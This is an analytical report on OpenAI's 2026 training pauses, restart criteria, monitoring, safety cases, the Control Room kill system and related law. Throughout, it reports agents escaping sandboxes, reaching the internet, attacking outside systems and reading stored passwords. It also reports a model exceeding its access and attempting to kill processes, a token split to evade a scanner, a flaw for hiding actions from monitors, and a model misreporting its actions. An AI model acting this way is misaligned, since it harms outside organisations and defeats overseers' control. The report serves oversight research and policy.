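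OpenAI paused the model and made four changes:

- It built tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving on these tests also made the model safer in real use.
- It trained the model further. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and training them on this skill kept them within their instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.
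- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

### What the replay missed

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running it in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access. By July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

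OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or how many actions the monitor missed. A small set of replays can easily miss a serious problem. If OpenAI had run 20 independent replays without a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still have been as high as about 14 per cent. Replays are also inexact, because the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way twice and OpenAI could not perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. In some replays the model may not have misbehaved at all.

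Three of the missed actions show what OpenAI meant by low severity. In one, the model started a second coding agent with a setting that unnecessarily removed restrictions. In another, it noticed that a machine had disappeared and, without good reason, logged into the same user's other machines. It also tried and failed to access other employees' machines. In the third, its commands had stopped responding, so it issued one that would have ended every program it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

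If OpenAI rated that last action as minor because the command failed, the rating was partly based on luck. A decision to restart a model should depend on what the model attempts, since the same command may work next time.

Restoring access only to a limited group was sensible because it restricted the damage an undetected fault could do. But the new safeguards covered only this kind of internal use. That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that had no comparable monitoring.

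### The August and September pauses

After that attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. It also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer.

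A second concern arose during the same weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards for such models during development, whereas models at the lower High level need them only before release. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

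| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What OpenAI did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | RL on models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until August 28 | Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products | Isolated workloads better, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training |
| Astra, from August 7 | Work that did not meet the new security rules | Work that did | Moved each workload to a more secure environment |
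| From September 20 | Training and testing of its most capable models | Attempts by AI agents to break out of the new environments | Removed live internet access and fixed flaws that the agents found |

None of these pauses stopped everything. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that work on customers' products continued in August. Some exceptions were necessary because a developer can't show that a model is safe to restart without running it in tests. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and used smaller runs to check its safeguards before it began the largest one. Stopping a small run loses less work, but small runs may not reveal faults that develop only with more training. The model behind the July attack had probed the surrounding systems more often as its training went on.

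OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold. It also describes a new test based on the July attack, in which OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is better evidence than a repaired server, because it concerns the model's own tendencies. However, the results cover only one kind of temptation, and Astra may have recognised some of the tests.

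On September 20, 23 days after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In August, OpenAI had described network controls designed to stop a single compromised workload from reaching the internet. At that time it had only begun to introduce some of its new requirements, and the September incident showed that the protection was still incomplete.

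### Eleven days offline

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company moved training offline and had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the attacking agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services. The agents used these weaknesses to escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses.

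One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk. But no new version had come out, so software that used the released version remained vulnerable.

According to the company's statement in The Tribune, the tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. There might still be a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice, so the restart depended on the monitors as well as the barriers.

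On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this. Dealing with the damage outside OpenAI also took longer than the pause. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

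### Safety cases

On September 28, during the September pause, OpenAI proposed a more systematic way to decide whether training may continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

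A safety case differs from a list of safeguards because it connects each safeguard to a claim. Suppose a developer claims that no agent in a training run can damage another company's systems. It might support the claim like this:

1. The training cluster has no connection to the internet. The evidence is a test of every shared service that the agents can reach.
2. If an agent does get out of its sandbox, the monitor will notice. The evidence is the share of deliberate break-out attempts that the monitor caught.
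3. After an alert, the run will stop before the agent can do serious harm. The evidence is a timed drill.

The author must also state when the argument would fail, for instance if the next model is much better at hacking than the models that tested the cluster. OpenAI's July evaluations would have failed at the first step, because a shared server could download files from the internet.

The guidelines combine containment, monitoring and measures against misbehaviour. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them. Developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block progress if the rate exceeds set limits. A severe alert should page somebody and automatically pause the run. The guidelines cover only RL training, so a model that passes needs a separate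 assessment before anyone uses it.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further elements, including written dissent, the ability to roll back, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He welcomes the proposal but doubts that even full compliance would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Under that rule, the command that timed out in OpenAI's replay would count in full.

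OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it may be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. But by November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead without asking, sometimes by using outside tools that might be unsafe. The September pause did not affect this model.

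Its predecessor had done well in OpenAI's tests of whether models keep to their authorised scope, so a repair in one version may not carry over to the next. A developer has to repeat its tests for each new model, including those it built from old incidents.

Stopping a model before release is much easier than withdrawing it afterwards. When OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, no customers depended on it and OpenAI had no past answers to correct. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model. If it starts again from that base, it will lose the later training but keep the expensive pre-training. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers felt that something was wrong.

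### Who decides what is good enough

Forlini reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level, to work out further safeguards. Training may resume when the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI decides what counts as adequate. If it doesn't publish its standard, the only public sign that the safeguards are adequate is that training has resumed. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI followed its procedure, but not whether it restarted too early.

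For example, the long-running model's new monitor caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but OpenAI had published no figure for how many the monitor had to catch.

OpenAI's best defence is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate all of a model's behaviour, as it wrote in July. Few people would have thought to test whether a model splits a token to get past a scanner. This is a good reason to add tests after an incident, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not announce a pass mark after building the tests and before running them. For example, it could have promised to restore access after 200 replays without a serious miss. A clean result would have limited the plausible rate of serious misses to about 1.5 per cent.

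Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the August pause on different grounds. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports her view that pacing development means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not that matches a fixed delay. A pause that lasts until such standards are met is more useful than one that simply runs for six weeks, but outsiders need to know the standards to judge whether the developer took enough time. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. A developer under that pressure can relax a standard more easily if nobody else has seen it.

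By November, OpenAI had made some of its conditions easier to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, a condition that an outside assessor can test more easily than a promise of "adequate" safeguards.

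OpenAI has agreements with four such assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run. Depending on their task, assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data. This could answer much of the objection if the assessors are allowed to publish a finding that a run restarted too soon. The agreements followed considerable pressure, including a lawsuit in which California alleges a "loss of control" in 80 incidents.

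On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability. The first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity.

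Perplexity has drawbacks as a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits. Even so, a shared threshold would reduce the commercial cost of waiting, since competitors would have to wait too.

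Anthropic, by contrast, argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

A restarted run may misbehave again, so the conditions for a restart should include a rule for stopping the run. Since August, OpenAI's teams have had to pause an activity that sets off a top-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

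The new rule changes the outcome when responders understand an alert but underestimate its seriousness. On June 27, they correctly traced a scan to agents that were using a shared server as a message board, but let the run continue. The alert was not false, so under the new rule they should have paused the run, provided the system had given the alert top priority. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have stopped the agents more than two hours before they read 956 stored passwords and keys.

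The 30 minutes are a compromise between stopping too often and stopping too late. Suppose that one in 20 severe alerts is real, and that half an hour of investigation identifies 15 of the 19 false ones. By waiting, the developer avoids 15 needless pauses for every real incident, which saves $300,000 if each pause would cost $20,000 in idle chips. But the real incident lasts half an hour longer, so waiting is worthwhile only if that half hour causes less than $300,000 of damage on average.

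This may well be true of a training run in an offline cluster, but it is much less likely if the agents already have passwords for another company's servers. A better rule would make the pause immediate when an agent can reach outside systems, though a single deadline for every alert is easy to remember. Interrupting a training run also loses relatively little work, because the developer can continue from a checkpoint.

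False alarms affect users more directly once a model is on sale. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Letting the user decide reduces interruptions, but a user who wants the task finished may approve an action without understanding it.

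OpenAI has since made the last step much faster. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November for its research infrastructure. It works as follows:

1. A researcher's job receives an identification number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
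3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the engine refuses all further requests.

The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the engine stores recent answers from Control Room to handle the number of requests. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often, or on the model complying. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engine refuses every request, so a technical failure could halt all the research connected to it. OpenAI accepted that risk to prevent agents from escaping control during an outage.

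The 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to stop the job. If people still take half an hour to decide, Control Room shortens the total time very little.

### Plans for responses short of shutdown

Control Room can end a research job, but a developer whose model has many customers also needs milder options. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) suggests blocking users, admitting only approved users, capping or filtering outputs, prohibiting risky uses, and removing particular abilities, such as access to tools.

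Anthropic combined two of these measures in the summer of 2026, when it brought back Mythos 5 only for approved organisations and Fable 5 behind a new classifier. A developer can also restore a model to a few users without tools, then remove one restriction at a time. If the fault returns, the latest change is a likely cause.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery with follow-up. Most of the work comes before the incident. The developer should keep control of access to the model and employ a team that maintains a response plan. It should also agree with customers beforehand that it may restrict the service, because otherwise it may have to argue about contracts while the model is doing harm.

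O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about emergency shutdown because people and businesses may already depend on the model. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages needs another way to sort them before the developer turns the model off. The developer also has a reason to hesitate, because it loses income and reputation. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers, standards bodies and regulators agree on a common approach. This would also help with restarts, but their framework does not specify what evidence is enough to justify one.

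OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a response plan with similar stages. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. OpenAI then rates the incident's severity, and response teams contain it and determine its cause, scope and impact. The company conducts a retrospective "if needed". Requiring one after every incident would be safer, since in July the responders did not know what colleagues had learned about the message board weeks earlier.

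The framework also bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, unless further safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that judgement. Those conditions could serve as triggers for a new pause. The framework does not give a separate test for ending a pause. It mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, so much of the training that OpenAI paused in 2026 would fall outside it.

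### Legal duties to stop and correct a system

Laws and official standards are clearer about stopping an AI system than about restarting it.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Stopping or correcting | Restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | People must be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt | No condition |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules | The system must meet the Act's requirements again |
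| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Organisations should assign responsibility for deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways | When the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | No condition, unless the developer's own framework contains one |

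The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as selecting job applicants. The category doesn't automatically cover a general-purpose model or a training run. Under amendments that entered into force in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

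Article 14 requires systems to be designed with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to rest in a safe state, so cutting the power may not be enough. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must act immediately and inform the companies that distribute or use it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

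Article 20 comes closest to a restart rule, because one response it allows is to bring the system back into compliance with the Act. The Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight, are published in advance, but they are broad and don't specify how many tests a repaired system must pass. For serious incidents, Article 73 adds a useful precaution by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

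The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards or restrict the model, then reassess the risks before restarting it. However, each developer largely defines for itself what risk is acceptable.

The framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations safely stop development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or imminent, and not resume until they can sufficiently manage the risks. This is sound advice, but it leaves "sufficiently" undefined, the same gap as in OpenAI's own rule.

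California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law gives the state no general power to order a shutdown or approve a restart, but a developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI wrote precise restart criteria into its framework, it could therefore be penalized for breaking them, which gives developers a reason to keep such criteria vague.

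US lawmakers were working towards an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). A law that lets officials stop a model should also state what evidence they need before they allow it to run again. Otherwise, a developer could face the uncertainty that Anthropic faced when the government kept Fable 5 offline for eighteen days without publishing the standard for its return.
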